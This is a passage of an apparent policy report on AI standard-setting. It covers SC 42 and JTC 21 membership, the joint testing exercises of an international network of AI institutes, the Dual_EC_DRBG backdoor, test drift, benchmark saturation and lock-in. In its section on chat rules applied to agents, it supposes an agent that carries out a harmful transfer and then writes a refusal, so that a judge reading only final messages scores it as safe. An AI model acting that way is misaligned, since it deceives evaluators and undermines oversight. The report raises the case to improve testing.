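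Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in several industries in the United States and Europe. European firms tended to learn about international product standards earlier and reported more success in influencing them. In accounting, the positions were reversed. One body sets American accounting rules, while Europe had separate national rules. American firms had the advantage there, so the size of the American economy can't explain both results.

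The firms judged their own influence, so a company that asked for little and got it could report more success than one that asked for a lot and got half. The surveys are also more than 15 years old. But the basic mechanism, in which early information leads to early involvement and then to influence, fits the rules of SC 42 well. An expert who hears about a proposal before the first draft can help choose the tasks, while a country that first hears about it at the enquiry stage can only vote and comment.

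The theory explains American influence on AI standards less well. An American chairs SC 42, ANSI runs its secretariat, and NIST's draft was a main source for the Network's guide. NIST's "zero drafts" may partly explain this influence, since they give American experts a common text before the international work begins. Large American companies also don't have to depend on ANSI for information or a hearing, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies.

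### What it means to lead a standard

Governments have noticed the advantage of joining standards work early. China's 2021 outline for developing its standards system called for the country to take a more active part in international work. The 2023 American strategy left companies in the lead but promised them more government support. In 2022 the EU changed its law so that only national standards bodies from the European Economic Area take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. This reduced the voting power of foreign companies in ETSI, which companies can join directly, but it didn't remove their experts from the working groups.

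China reportedly leads work on 78 AI standards. The significance of that number depends on whether "leads" means proposing the project, supplying the project leader or editor, or providing the group's convenor. These roles carry different amounts of power. The proposer chooses the scope, while an editor follows the group's instructions and a convenor may run a group whose main drafts came from elsewhere.

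The total of 78 standards is also too large to describe SC 42 alone. The committee had 101 published documents and active projects in 2025, so China would have to lead more than three quarters of its work, which is very unlikely. The count probably includes standards from other organisations, such as the ITU, or uses a loose definition of leading.

Some Chinese cities have paid companies for taking leading roles in international standards, which gives companies a reason to start projects even when nobody needs them. One widely used test method could also matter more than 20 technical reports that nobody reads. A better measure of influence than the number of projects would be how much of a Chinese first draft remained in the published text, and how many companies then used that text.

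### Who designed the Network's tests, and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates design authority from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. It also divides design authority into two kinds. An institute with "framework authority" decides what counts as harm and how to score it, while one with "content authority" contributes tasks, data or languages within a framework that others have set.

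They applied these ideas to the Network's three joint testing exercises, making one record per institute per exercise. That gave ten records for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, in which the United States did not take part. For each record, they noted whether the institute had led, added something new such as tasks or scoring prompts, or only translated, annotated and analysed, and separately whether it had run any models.

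Only 22 of the 29 records have a known role, because the report on the first exercise names only the three leading institutes and the coders could not determine the roles of the other seven. All three leading institutes ran models in that exercise. The table covers the other two exercises. "Design" means an institute added its own tasks, tools, scoring prompts or test variations, and "support" means it only translated, annotated or analysed.

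| Institute | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Support |
| Australia | Design, and ran models | Design, and ran models |
| France | Design | Design, and ran models |
| South Korea | Support | Design, and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Support | Support, and ran models |
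| Kenya | Support | Design |
| Canada | Support | Support |
| United States | Support | Did not take part |

Institutes led in eight of the 22 records and ran models in all eight. They ran models in only five of the other 14. An institute could also count as a lead for writing the core method or the annotation guide without running any models, so the coding rules don't guarantee this pattern.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, it annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten of the 156 tasks, covering fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents needed for them. Singapore ran these tasks on its own testing platform and supplied the annotation guide. Kenya could therefore include impersonation in the test, but could not decide whether an agent should pass if it began to impersonate someone and then stopped.

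Canada's record looks much like Kenya's, although Canada is far richer. It translated, annotated and wrote up Cantonese and Farsi results, and the reports don't mention it running a model. A lack of national wealth therefore can't be the whole explanation. France contributed a cybersecurity benchmark to the second exercise, with no recorded model runs, then ran its own variations in the third. Kenya could make the same change if there is another exercise.

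Adan and colleagues point out that the reports can't show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Both models in the second exercise had openly available weights, so Kenya didn't need a developer's permission to run them. Kenya may have lacked the computing power, or the members may have agreed that one institute should run everything the same way, which makes results easier to compare. The leads also wrote much of the reports and may have described their own work more fully, so an institute may have run a model even if the report doesn't mention it.

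The coding involves some judgement. Three researchers coded the cases separately and settled their differences by discussion, but they didn't publish how often they had disagreed. Readers can check individual entries against the accompanying descriptions of what each institute did, but can't tell how many were hard to decide.

The paper's most serious suggestion is that the institutes best able to notice scoring mistakes had the least control over the scoring. In the third exercise, the automated judges did worst in three languages. Two are from India, which isn't in the Network, and the other is Kiswahili, whose Kenyan annotators didn't set the scoring rules. In the second exercise, though, the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases, even though Japan was one of the leads, so a leading role evidently doesn't protect a language from bad scoring. Adan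 and colleagues don't say that the division of authority caused the errors, and the Japanese result supports that caution.

Adan and colleagues also looked at 12 evaluation projects in Africa. African researchers who controlled the design but depended on other organisations for computing power or model access never had more than partial independence. One team designed a benchmark in six African languages but tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, which could have ended the arrangement. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. But the dependence is still a real problem, because a team in that position can publish one critical study and then may not be able to test the next model.

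They propose that each member lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. This would give Kenya full design authority. But if each of the nine members wrote its own scoring rule, results would be much harder to compare across languages. The members could avoid this by letting one institute set the rule for a group of tasks in every language, so that Kenya's rule on fraud would also apply to the English and Japanese versions.

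### Counting the members of JTC 21

Readers at least know which institutes took part in the Network, but JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its experts. The two attempts to find out who they work for produced opposite results.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said online, many of them on LinkedIn, that they took part in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and the remaining 29 fell outside these groups. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

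The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Two months before the questionnaire went out, the European Commission had accepted that industry had a majority. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it wrote that more than 200 experts were registered and that it had no official figures on their backgrounds. The Commission had the experts' names but couldn't count how many represented each interest, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

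The missing people could account for the whole difference. If there were exactly 200 experts, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57. Companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of those 57 came from industry, and about 68% if all of them did. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn probably aren't typical either, since a consultant has more reason to do so than a civil servant.

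The questionnaire could be wrong in the other direction, because people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it. The Commission's account gives no response rate or breakdown.

Consultants are another likely cause. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry because they may be speaking for a client, but a self-employed consultant who filled in the questionnaire could reasonably have ticked "independent". Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group cuts industry's share of the 143 from 55% to 38%, so the two counts may well describe much the same committee.

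Neither count measures influence. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. Discussing each for ten minutes would take about 67 hours. An expert whose employer pays for the time can attend all of it, while a volunteer from a small charity has to choose which requests matter most. A volunteer who misses the meeting on how to measure harm to children may have no influence on that decision, however well charities are represented on paper.

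### The rule on names, and the small-business convenor

The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct bars members from revealing another participant's identity or affiliation when they use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes, unless that person agrees. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the rule without this qualification, which makes it sound like a complete ban. Members may name themselves, as 143 people did. But one participant from a nonprofit told the Observatory that they couldn't even discuss who was on the committee, so members may be applying the rule more strictly than its wording requires.

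Secrecy about employers can also mislead the participants themselves. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they hear only a speaker's name and country. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed very similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. This is one person's account, but Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen a milder case, in which an expert from one company defended a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation.

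A convenor judging consensus could easily mistake agreement among seven employees of one company for agreement among seven countries. Asking everyone at the start of each meeting to name their employer and any client paying them would reduce this risk without making anything public.

Large companies share the important posts with organisations that represent small businesses and workers. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, which is responsible for standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. This group produced EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has so far cited for the AI Act. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group.

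These organisations rely on public money. The Commission gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, ETUC €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million for their work on all standards, including those on AI. Small Business Standards is hard to classify when counting industry members against everyone else. It represents businesses, but a firm with ten employees may want the opposite of what Microsoft wants, particularly on the cost of tests.

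### Does industry's presence amount to capture?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that JTC 21 is undergoing capture, in which the companies subject to a rule shape it to serve themselves at the public's expense. Companies that sell AI hold many of the seats, prefer light standards that are hard to enforce, and have the staff and experience to get them.

Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, supported part of the argument when he said that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explained how companies can influence a text before the debate begins. A draft often starts with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. If the group builds on that policy, the company will find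 the standard easy to meet, while its critics have to argue for each change.

The European Commission replies that turning legal duties into specifications takes people who know the technology, and that companies will be the standards' main users. According to ETUC, Commission officials said at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that the delays were largely due to a lack of technical expertise.

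This is a good reason to include company engineers, but it doesn't show that their influence is harmless. An engineer who knows how to measure bias may also know which measure the employer's product would pass. Some of the decisions also aren't technical. When she opened her inquiry, Teresa Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the committee would have to make broader discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights. For example, experience building recruitment software doesn't make someone an authority on how many qualified women an employer may wrongly reject.

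Industry's presence in a group doesn't prove that industry controls the text, partly because companies disagree with each other. A bank that buys software for credit decisions has reason to want strict tests, since it will have to deal with the customers if the software is unfair. The Commission's review also makes it harder for companies to get a weak text through. In late 2025, Commission officials found that the draft on cybersecurity wasn't good enough to support a presumption of conformity, and the group started a thorough rewrite.

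To show that companies captured the group, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts and find that companies' comments repeatedly weakened the requirements, that the group accepted those comments without good reasons, and that the Commission let the result pass. The drafts, comments and minutes needed for this are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory has shown that large companies have the opportunity and a motive to weaken the requirements, but not which clauses, if any, they changed. The Commission can't easily prove that they changed none.

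Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, to make consultants disclose their clients, and to improve the balance of interests. It suggested following the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require members to declare they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. That is a convincing objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to publishing affiliations, which wouldn't exclude anyone.

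The Commission also worries that disclosure could hurt the business model of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Publishing full drafts could reduce sales, because some buyers might make do with a late draft, but naming the people who wrote a standard wouldn't. Privacy is a better reason to be cautious about names, though the committee could publish the number of experts from each employer without naming anyone.

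In April 2026 the European Ombudsman arranged a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. She addressed her 27 November request for more transparency to the Commission because her office oversees EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The Commission doesn't have to comply. If it wants to, it could start with its standardisation request, which already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve different interests. A future standardisation request could ask them to publish those reports, with figures on employers.

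### Open membership and Dual_EC_DRBG

The Commission also responds to complaints about secrecy by saying that any interested person or organisation can apply to a national body and take part. If enough outsiders join, someone should notice a bad clause, but noticing it may not be enough, as an earlier standard for generating random numbers shows.

Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating these numbers, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. NIST included it as one of four methods in a standard published in June 2006, and it also appeared in an ISO/IEC standard.

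The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. The generator also keeps a secret number, s. In each round it does two things:

1. It calculates sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

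Finding s from sQ would take impossibly long, but the person who chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can recover sQ by trying all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, then multiply it by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which contains the next secret number. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can tell from the points whether someone knows d.

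People involved in the work saw the problem early. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A colleague replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way that others could check, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the company Certicom applied for a patent that described both the back door and how to prevent it. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the danger at a major cryptography conference in August 2007.

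NIST kept the method in its standard and did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after the *New York Times* reported on leaked NSA documents. One document described how the NSA had eventually become the standard's "sole editor". NIST removed the method from its draft revision in April 2014, nearly eight years after first publishing the standard.

Because participation was open, experts outside the NSA found the weakness and explained it in public. None of them had the authority to change the text, and NIST deferred to the NSA's expertise, so the weakness was not corrected. The critics also had little reason to keep fighting, because the standard contained three other methods that a careful engineer could use instead. Less careful engineers went on trusting the fourth. Under the ISO and IEC definition of consensus, a concern that nobody follows up does not count as sustained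 opposition.

Reviewers of an AI test could face a similar problem if a developer contributes a benchmark. They can read every task and check every answer, but they can't tell from these whether the developer has already trained its model on them. Kelsey's question about where Q came from is worth asking here too. The working group could require contributors to document how they made the tasks and who has had access to them, and have someone else write new tasks for the final score.

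## Drift: how a rule's effect changes while its text stays the same

Some tests are sound when a working group adopts them but become faulty later because the systems they apply to change. Political scientists call this drift, an idea they developed by studying pensions, health insurance and wages. By contrast, a test is faulty from the start if the developer that contributed it had already trained its own model on it.

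### Drift and its neighbours

Most US welfare programmes survived attempts to cut them in the late twentieth century, but Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that they came to protect people against fewer of the risks they faced. As employers cut private health benefits, for example, public programmes didn't expand to fill the gap. Hacker called this drift, meaning that a policy's effect changes without much change in its structure, usually because society has changed around it.

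Drift can be accidental or strategic. In the early 1990s, opponents of public health insurance could get their way without repealing anything, by defeating reforms that would have made up for shrinking private benefits. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) goes further and defines drift as the result of people deliberately holding a rule in place. Its example is the American minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Here, drift also includes accidental cases, because an AI test may need updating without anyone having noticed.

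Slow changes of this sort are easy to miss. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on rich democracies, complained that scholars tended either to understate such changes or to treat them as minor adjustments that kept the existing system going. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, followed their scheme and distinguished drift from three other kinds of change:

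- Conversion occurs when people turn an existing rule to a new use. American companies persuaded courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act, a law against business monopolies, to trade unions.
- Layering adds new rules to old ones that stay in place, as when a government adds voluntary private pensions to a public scheme.
- Displacement removes the old rules and puts new ones in their place.

Mahoney and Thelen count amendments as layering. For standards, it is more useful to treat open revision as a separate category. In open revision, the body responsible for a text changes it through its normal procedure, as when the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice rewrote the text and published successive drafts.

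Four questions distinguish the five kinds of change.

| | Did the text change? | Did the purpose change? | Did the world change? | Did anyone with authority decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | No | Yes | No, or they decided against an update |
| Conversion | No | Yes | Possibly | Often only the people applying the rule |
| Layering | Only by addition | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Displacement | Yes, a new text replaces it | Possibly | Possibly | Usually |
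| Open revision | Yes | Usually not | Usually | Yes |

Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where opponents can easily block formal changes and the people who apply a rule have a lot of discretion. Both conditions hold for much AI testing. In SC 42, just over a third of the participating members who vote can block a new version of a standard, and the Network's guide leaves many choices to evaluators.

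Drift is harder to prove than a change of wording because part of the evidence is that nobody acted. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) points out that the concept therefore demands a lot of evidence. A researcher needs measures of what the rule used to do and what it does now, and a reason to think that changes in the world caused the difference, all of which are available for European car testing.

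### The European car test

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was the laboratory test that produced the official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) figures for European cars. Technicians put a car on rollers and drove it through a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators last amended the test in the 1990s, and it stayed in use until the end of the 2010s.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared cars' official emissions figures with what they emitted on the road. The road estimates below use data from Spritmonitor, a website where drivers in Germany record their fuel purchases and distances driven. The gap is the difference between the two figures as a percentage of the official one.

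| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
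| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over this period, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. The EU had required carmakers to reach an average of 130 g/km by 2015, and by official measurements they did so two years early. By this estimate, the cars they sold in 2013 emitted about 166 g/km on the road.

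The size of the gap depends on the data. Tietge and colleagues combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars, including company cars, and found a gap of 8% for 2001 and 39% for 2017. Earlier ICCT editions gave 38% for 2013, about 42% for 2015 (ICCT, 2016) and about 42% for 2016 (*From Laboratory to Road*, ICCT, 2017). The 2019 edition revised the 2016 figure to 40%. Drivers who record their fuel use may also be unusual, but that would explain the trend only if they had become steadily more unusual for 16 years, and the trend appears in all 15 sources.

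New equipment explains some of the growth. Air conditioning and entertainment systems became standard, and they use energy on the road but stay off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary save more fuel in the laboratory than in ordinary driving.

Most of the growth came from the way carmakers used the rules. Laboratories set the rollers' resistance using figures for how much air and tyres slow the car down, which carmakers supplied. Independent testers measured higher values. One study that Tietge and colleagues reviewed attributed more than a third of the gap to this difference, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and other flexibility in the laboratory procedure. The two estimates may overlap, so they can't be added.

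Mahoney and Thelen distinguish drift, which comes from neglect, from conversion, in which people actively exploit a rule's ambiguities. By that standard the NEDC is a mixture, because air conditioning is an example of drift and the resistance values are an example of conversion. But governments kept using the test for its original purpose, measuring how much CO2 cars emit, and much of the exploitation followed a change in the world outside the test.

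That change was the EU's CO2 law of 2009, which replaced a voluntary scheme with mandatory targets and penalties. The gap had been growing by about 1.3 percentage points a year since 2001. It grew by about 3.2 points a year from 2009 to 2015, then levelled off once carmakers had met the 2015 target. Tietge and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the plateau, including falling diesel sales and carmakers running out of loopholes. Still, the timing suggests that a test can deteriorate much faster once money depends on the result. Legislators who attach penalties to an AI benchmark should expect developers to study its tolerances as carefully as the carmakers did.

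### Replacing the test through a UN working group

In November 2007, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations set up an informal group under its pollution working party to prepare a new test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The gap was then about 13%, and about four fifths of its growth between 2001 and 2017 came after that work began. Recognising the drift therefore did little to stop it, although the old text was still in force only because the new one wasn't ready.

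Experts from industry, universities and public authorities wrote the WLTP vehicle test procedure, according to *UNECE World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* by FOEN, the Swiss environment office. In early 2014 the WLTP informal group's chair and drafting coordinator came from the European Union and its vice-chair from Japan. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the WLTP Informal Group* (2014), one of its two technical secretaries represented OICA, the carmakers' international association, so the companies whose cars would be tested had a representative among the people running the group.

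The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014) explains how the group built the new driving pattern. Participating countries collected data from real driving, and the group weighted the data by each region's share of the distance driven worldwide. It then cut the recordings into periods of idling and "short trips" between stops. It recombined these at random into many possible cycles, chose the one that best matched the original data, and adjusted it so that test drivers could follow it.

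The group also made compromises. It set wider tolerances than the best laboratories needed so that laboratories with older equipment could run the test. It put off work on air-conditioning efficiency, one of the known causes of the gap, until a second phase planned for 2014 to 2018. The forum adopted the first version in March 2014, the year EU legislators had wanted a more realistic test to start. The EU began using the WLTP in September 2017 and extended it to all new cars a year later.

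For CO2 figures, this was displacement, since the WLTP replaced the NEDC. The EU added an on-road test of polluting gases at about the same time. That was layering, because cars still had to pass the laboratory test.

The WLTP worked much better at first. Among cars built in 2018, the gap was 7.7% for those tested under the WLTP and 32.7% for those tested under the NEDC, according to ICCT (2024). But by 2022 the WLTP gap had reached 14.1%. It grew by 6.4 percentage points in four years, slightly faster than the NEDC gap grew before 2009.

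*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used better data, from on-board fuel meters in about 8 million cars. It found that the gap for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, rose only from 18% for cars registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. Its updated estimates from Spritmonitor were lower, at 11% to 12%, but also rising. The WLTP has therefore probably drifted, though more slowly than the 2024 figures suggest.

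The gap was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or fuel. It rose from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. At the 2023 average, a plug-in hybrid with an official figure of 30 g/km would emit about 150 g/km on the road. The main reason is that the WLTP assumes people drive these cars on electricity much more than they do.

Only the growth from 265% to 401% can be drift. The assumption was already badly wrong for cars registered in 2021, and an error that was in a rule from the start isn't drift. The same distinction applies to AI tests. A benchmark that never measured hacking ability well would have needed correcting even if models had stopped improving.

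The main lesson that EU legislators drew from the NEDC was to measure fuel use on the road. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the European Commission must use the data to make sure that WLTP figures stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency (EEA). Under the NEDC, outside researchers had to measure the drift with data from drivers, magazines and fuel cards. AI testing has no equivalent of the fuel meter, because no official system routinely measures what models do in use so that regulators can compare the results with test scores.

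### When models outgrow a benchmark

Newer models can quickly approach the maximum score on a fixed benchmark, as they did on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks that the Network used in July 2025. The AI developer Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved about 36% of the tasks with ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, solved about 77%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of them with 30 attempts at each. The extra attempts raise the last result somewhat, and Anthropic left out a few of the 40 tasks, but a stronger model had little room to score higher.

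These numbers aren't comparable with the Network's much lower ones, because the institutes averaged the attempts and used openly available models with different software.

Drift begins near the top of a benchmark's scale, where two models can both score close to 100% although one is much more dangerous. Rising scores alone aren't drift. When the Cybench score went from 36% to 77%, the benchmark worked as intended, because it showed that models had become better at such tasks.

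Suppose a government had decided early in 2025 that a developer must notify it whenever a model solves at least half of Cybench within ten attempts. The rule would have excluded Sonnet 3.7 and covered Sonnet 4.5. As other developers caught up, it would have applied to nearly every advanced model, and officials who had expected a few urgent warnings would receive routine forms. By the four questions, this is clearly drift, because the rule's text and purpose are the same, the models have changed, and nobody has decided that the government should receive more notifications.

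A saturated benchmark fails differently from the NEDC. Laboratory results under the NEDC still varied between cars, but they predicted performance on the road less and less accurately. Cybench scores could be accurate and still be too close together to tell models apart. Harder tasks would spread the scores out, but they would not necessarily make them better predictors of real attacks, because a model can be very good at artificial puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text and less good at breaking into a company.

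People can easily see when scores reach a test's ceiling. The NEDC's problem was harder to see because its results kept improving, which looked like success.

### Chat rules applied to agents

A definition can also drift when people apply it to systems it was not written for. For a chatbot that can only produce text, a safety test can define safe behaviour as refusing a harmful request, and a judge can check this by reading the answer. An agent with access to a bank account may transfer stolen money and then write a refusal, and a judge who reads only the answer would wrongly mark the behaviour as safe.

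An agent might get 100 harmful requests, refuse 60 immediately, start on 25 before apologising and stopping, and complete 15. A judge that reads only the final messages would give it a refusal rate of 85%. A judge that also looks at the agent's actions, and counts starting as a failure, would give it 60%. The evaluator could write the rule as "the model refuses the request" in both cases. The first judge uses the chat-era method unchanged, and now misses 25 cases where the agent took harmful actions that a chatbot couldn't have taken.

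The Network avoided the worst of this drift in its third exercise by openly revising the test. It turned chatbot questions into requests for action and required an outright refusal of harmful requests. Some of the drift returned, however, because the automated judges graded leniently.

The results can't show how large the drift was, because the earlier exercise on chatbots used different models and tasks. To measure it, an institute would have to test one model on the same harmful requests twice, first as a chatbot and then with tools, and mark both sets of responses under the original definition.

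Singapore's Part 8 could have this problem as soon as it is published. An agent's instructions to its tools are usually text, so an assessor could apply this specification for text systems to an agent and follow every requirement without checking what the tools did. SC 42 can prevent this while the document is still a draft by stating whether agents are in scope. After publication, that change would require an amendment or a new edition, and in the meantime companies could truthfully say that their agents had passed.

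The Network's guide carries less risk, because its authors have said that it leaves out most of the problems of testing agents.

### Three bodies that dropped "safety"

Three official bodies removed the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the Network took its present name in December. These changes were not drift, because people with authority made them openly. But a new name may reflect a new purpose or only describe the old work in more acceptable words.

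The British government said that its renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. It added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Weapons and cyberattacks had been among the institute's main subjects from the start, along with loss of control over AI and effects on society. After the change, the institute continued to test advanced models and led the Network's work on cybersecurity. It also started a fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and is central to the older meaning of "AI safety".

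The American change went deeper. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI was still responsible for testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also had to assess rival countries' AI systems and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. Under its old name, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested American models before release. One of CAISI's best-known publications of 2025 compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models and judged the American ones better and more secure.

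The Network kept the same ten members, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that the members confirmed a change in both "mandate and name". It describes the new emphasis as long-term work on rigorous and comparable evaluation. That emphasis fits the joint tests the members ran before December and the guidance they have published since.

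| Body | Mandate | Members and partners | Published work | What kind of change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | More emphasis on security and crime | Closer work with the Home Office | Model tests continued, with new funding for alignment | Mostly relabelling |
| US institute | New duties to promote and protect American AI | Kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic | Guidance on testing, and comparisons with Chinese models | Partial conversion |
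| The Network | Measurement and evaluation in place of safety | The same ten members | Joint tests before, shared guidance after | Mostly relabelling, with some narrowing |

CAISI is only a partial conversion because much of the old work survived. It is also an unusual one. Mahoney and Thelen describe people reinterpreting a rule while its text stays the same, but the American government announced a new mandate. It put the institute itself, with its expertise and its place in NIST, to a new use.

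Some good evidence supports the view that the renamings were a retreat from safety. All three happened within ten months, and the American and British institutes are two of the Network's most influential members. The United States also stayed out of the third joint exercise, which began a month after CAISI was renamed. The guide that followed leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, although the earlier exercises had covered some of both. Such a guide would suit a government that wanted to appear active on AI while avoiding arguments about what companies should be allowed to release.

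The other reading is that the members narrowed their claims to what they could measure. Their exercises had shown how hard it is to agree on what counts as safe. Ten governments can agree on how to report uncertainty even if they disagree about how often an agent should refuse. On this view, "measurement" described the Network's work more accurately, and CADE even treats the old focus on institutional safety frameworks as narrower than the new one.

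The second reading explains the Network better, because its methods and members hardly changed, and the first explains the American institute better. But the two readings overlap, because institutes that publish only what they can measure reliably will say most about whether a model can do something dangerous and least about whether it will. AISI says the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents' capabilities. If that guidance also covers how agents behave when nobody has told them to do harm, there will be less reason to think the Network is retreating from safety. If it covers only what agents are able to do, the Network will have dropped much of what "safety" used to mean, as well as the word itself.

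## Lock-in: why early choices become hard to change

Drift does more harm when people cannot easily drop a test that has stopped working. By the time a test stops working, laboratories may have built software around it, auditors may have trained on it, and companies may have years of results that they want to compare with new ones. They may then keep using the test even if a better one exists, which is called lock-in.

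### Telling lock-in from a good choice

A test's age doesn't show that its users are locked in. The old European emissions test stayed in use for almost ten years after work on its replacement began, but the replacement was unfinished for more than six of those years.

Institutes are locked in to a test if only the money and effort of switching keeps them from dropping it. A test they would keep anyway, because it is better than the alternatives, is a good choice that has lasted. Often nobody knows which is true, because nobody has compared the test with anything else.

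An institute can be locked in to an old test and still be right to keep it. Even if a new test would be better, the burden of switching may outweigh the added benefit.

### Arthur's model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), gives the best-known explanation of how lock-in arises. In his model, users arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Each newcomer weighs this benefit against their own preference and keeps the technology they choose.

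Suppose a newcomer choosing between technologies A and B prefers B by an amount d, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds s to its value. The newcomer will still pick A if it leads B by more than d/s adopters.

The adopters could be institutes choosing between two ways of testing AI agents. Each earlier adopter helps the next one by fixing bugs and publishing results for comparison. If d is 6 and s is 0.5, A needs a lead of more than 12.

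| A's lead over B | Gain from choosing A, for an institute that prefers B | Gain from choosing A, for an institute that prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 6 | −3 | 9 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 |

Once A is 13 ahead, even institutes that prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets 13 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, calls these two points absorbing barriers, because the process can reach them but never leave. With an unlimited supply of adopters, one method is certain to win eventually, but nobody can predict which from the preferences alone.

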